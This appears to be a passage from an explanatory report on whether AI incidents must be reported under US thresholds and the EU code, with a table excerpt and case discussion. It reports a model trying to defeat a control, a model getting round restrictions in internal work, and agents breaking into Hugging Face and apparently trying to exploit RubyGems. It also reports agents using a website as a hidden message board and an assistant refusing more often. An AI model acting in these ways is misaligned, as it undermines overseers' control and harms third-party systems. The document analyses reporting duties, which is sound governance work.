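| A programming assistant writes worse code or refuses more often | Below, unless serious harm follows | Below |
| A model gets round restrictions during internal work, with no damage | Probably a near miss | Reportable only if it deceives the developer and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk |

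The death probably doesn't meet the American thresholds, because bad advice isn't obviously a "loss of control" and one death is far short of 50. Even 51 separate deaths might not qualify, because a catastrophic risk has to arise from a single incident that also involves one of the listed kinds of conduct.

OpenAI's long-running model is harder to classify. It tried to defeat a control, but in one case told its user what it was doing, so "deceptive techniques" is a poor description. The EU code covers a model's entire life, including internal use, but the reported actions don't appear to have caused serious harm.

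The EU reporting threshold is also uncertain in practice. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in but not a separate incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a software registry. Researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face break-in reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

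Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another case, in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, writes that the company filed a report even though the event didn't clearly meet the legal definition, while Euractiv writes that it filed none.

Companies that follow the EU code can't ignore regressions below the threshold. The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. According to Hennis, a company must reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable. After a serious incident, the company must also report any related pattern it has detected, such as data on earlier near misses.
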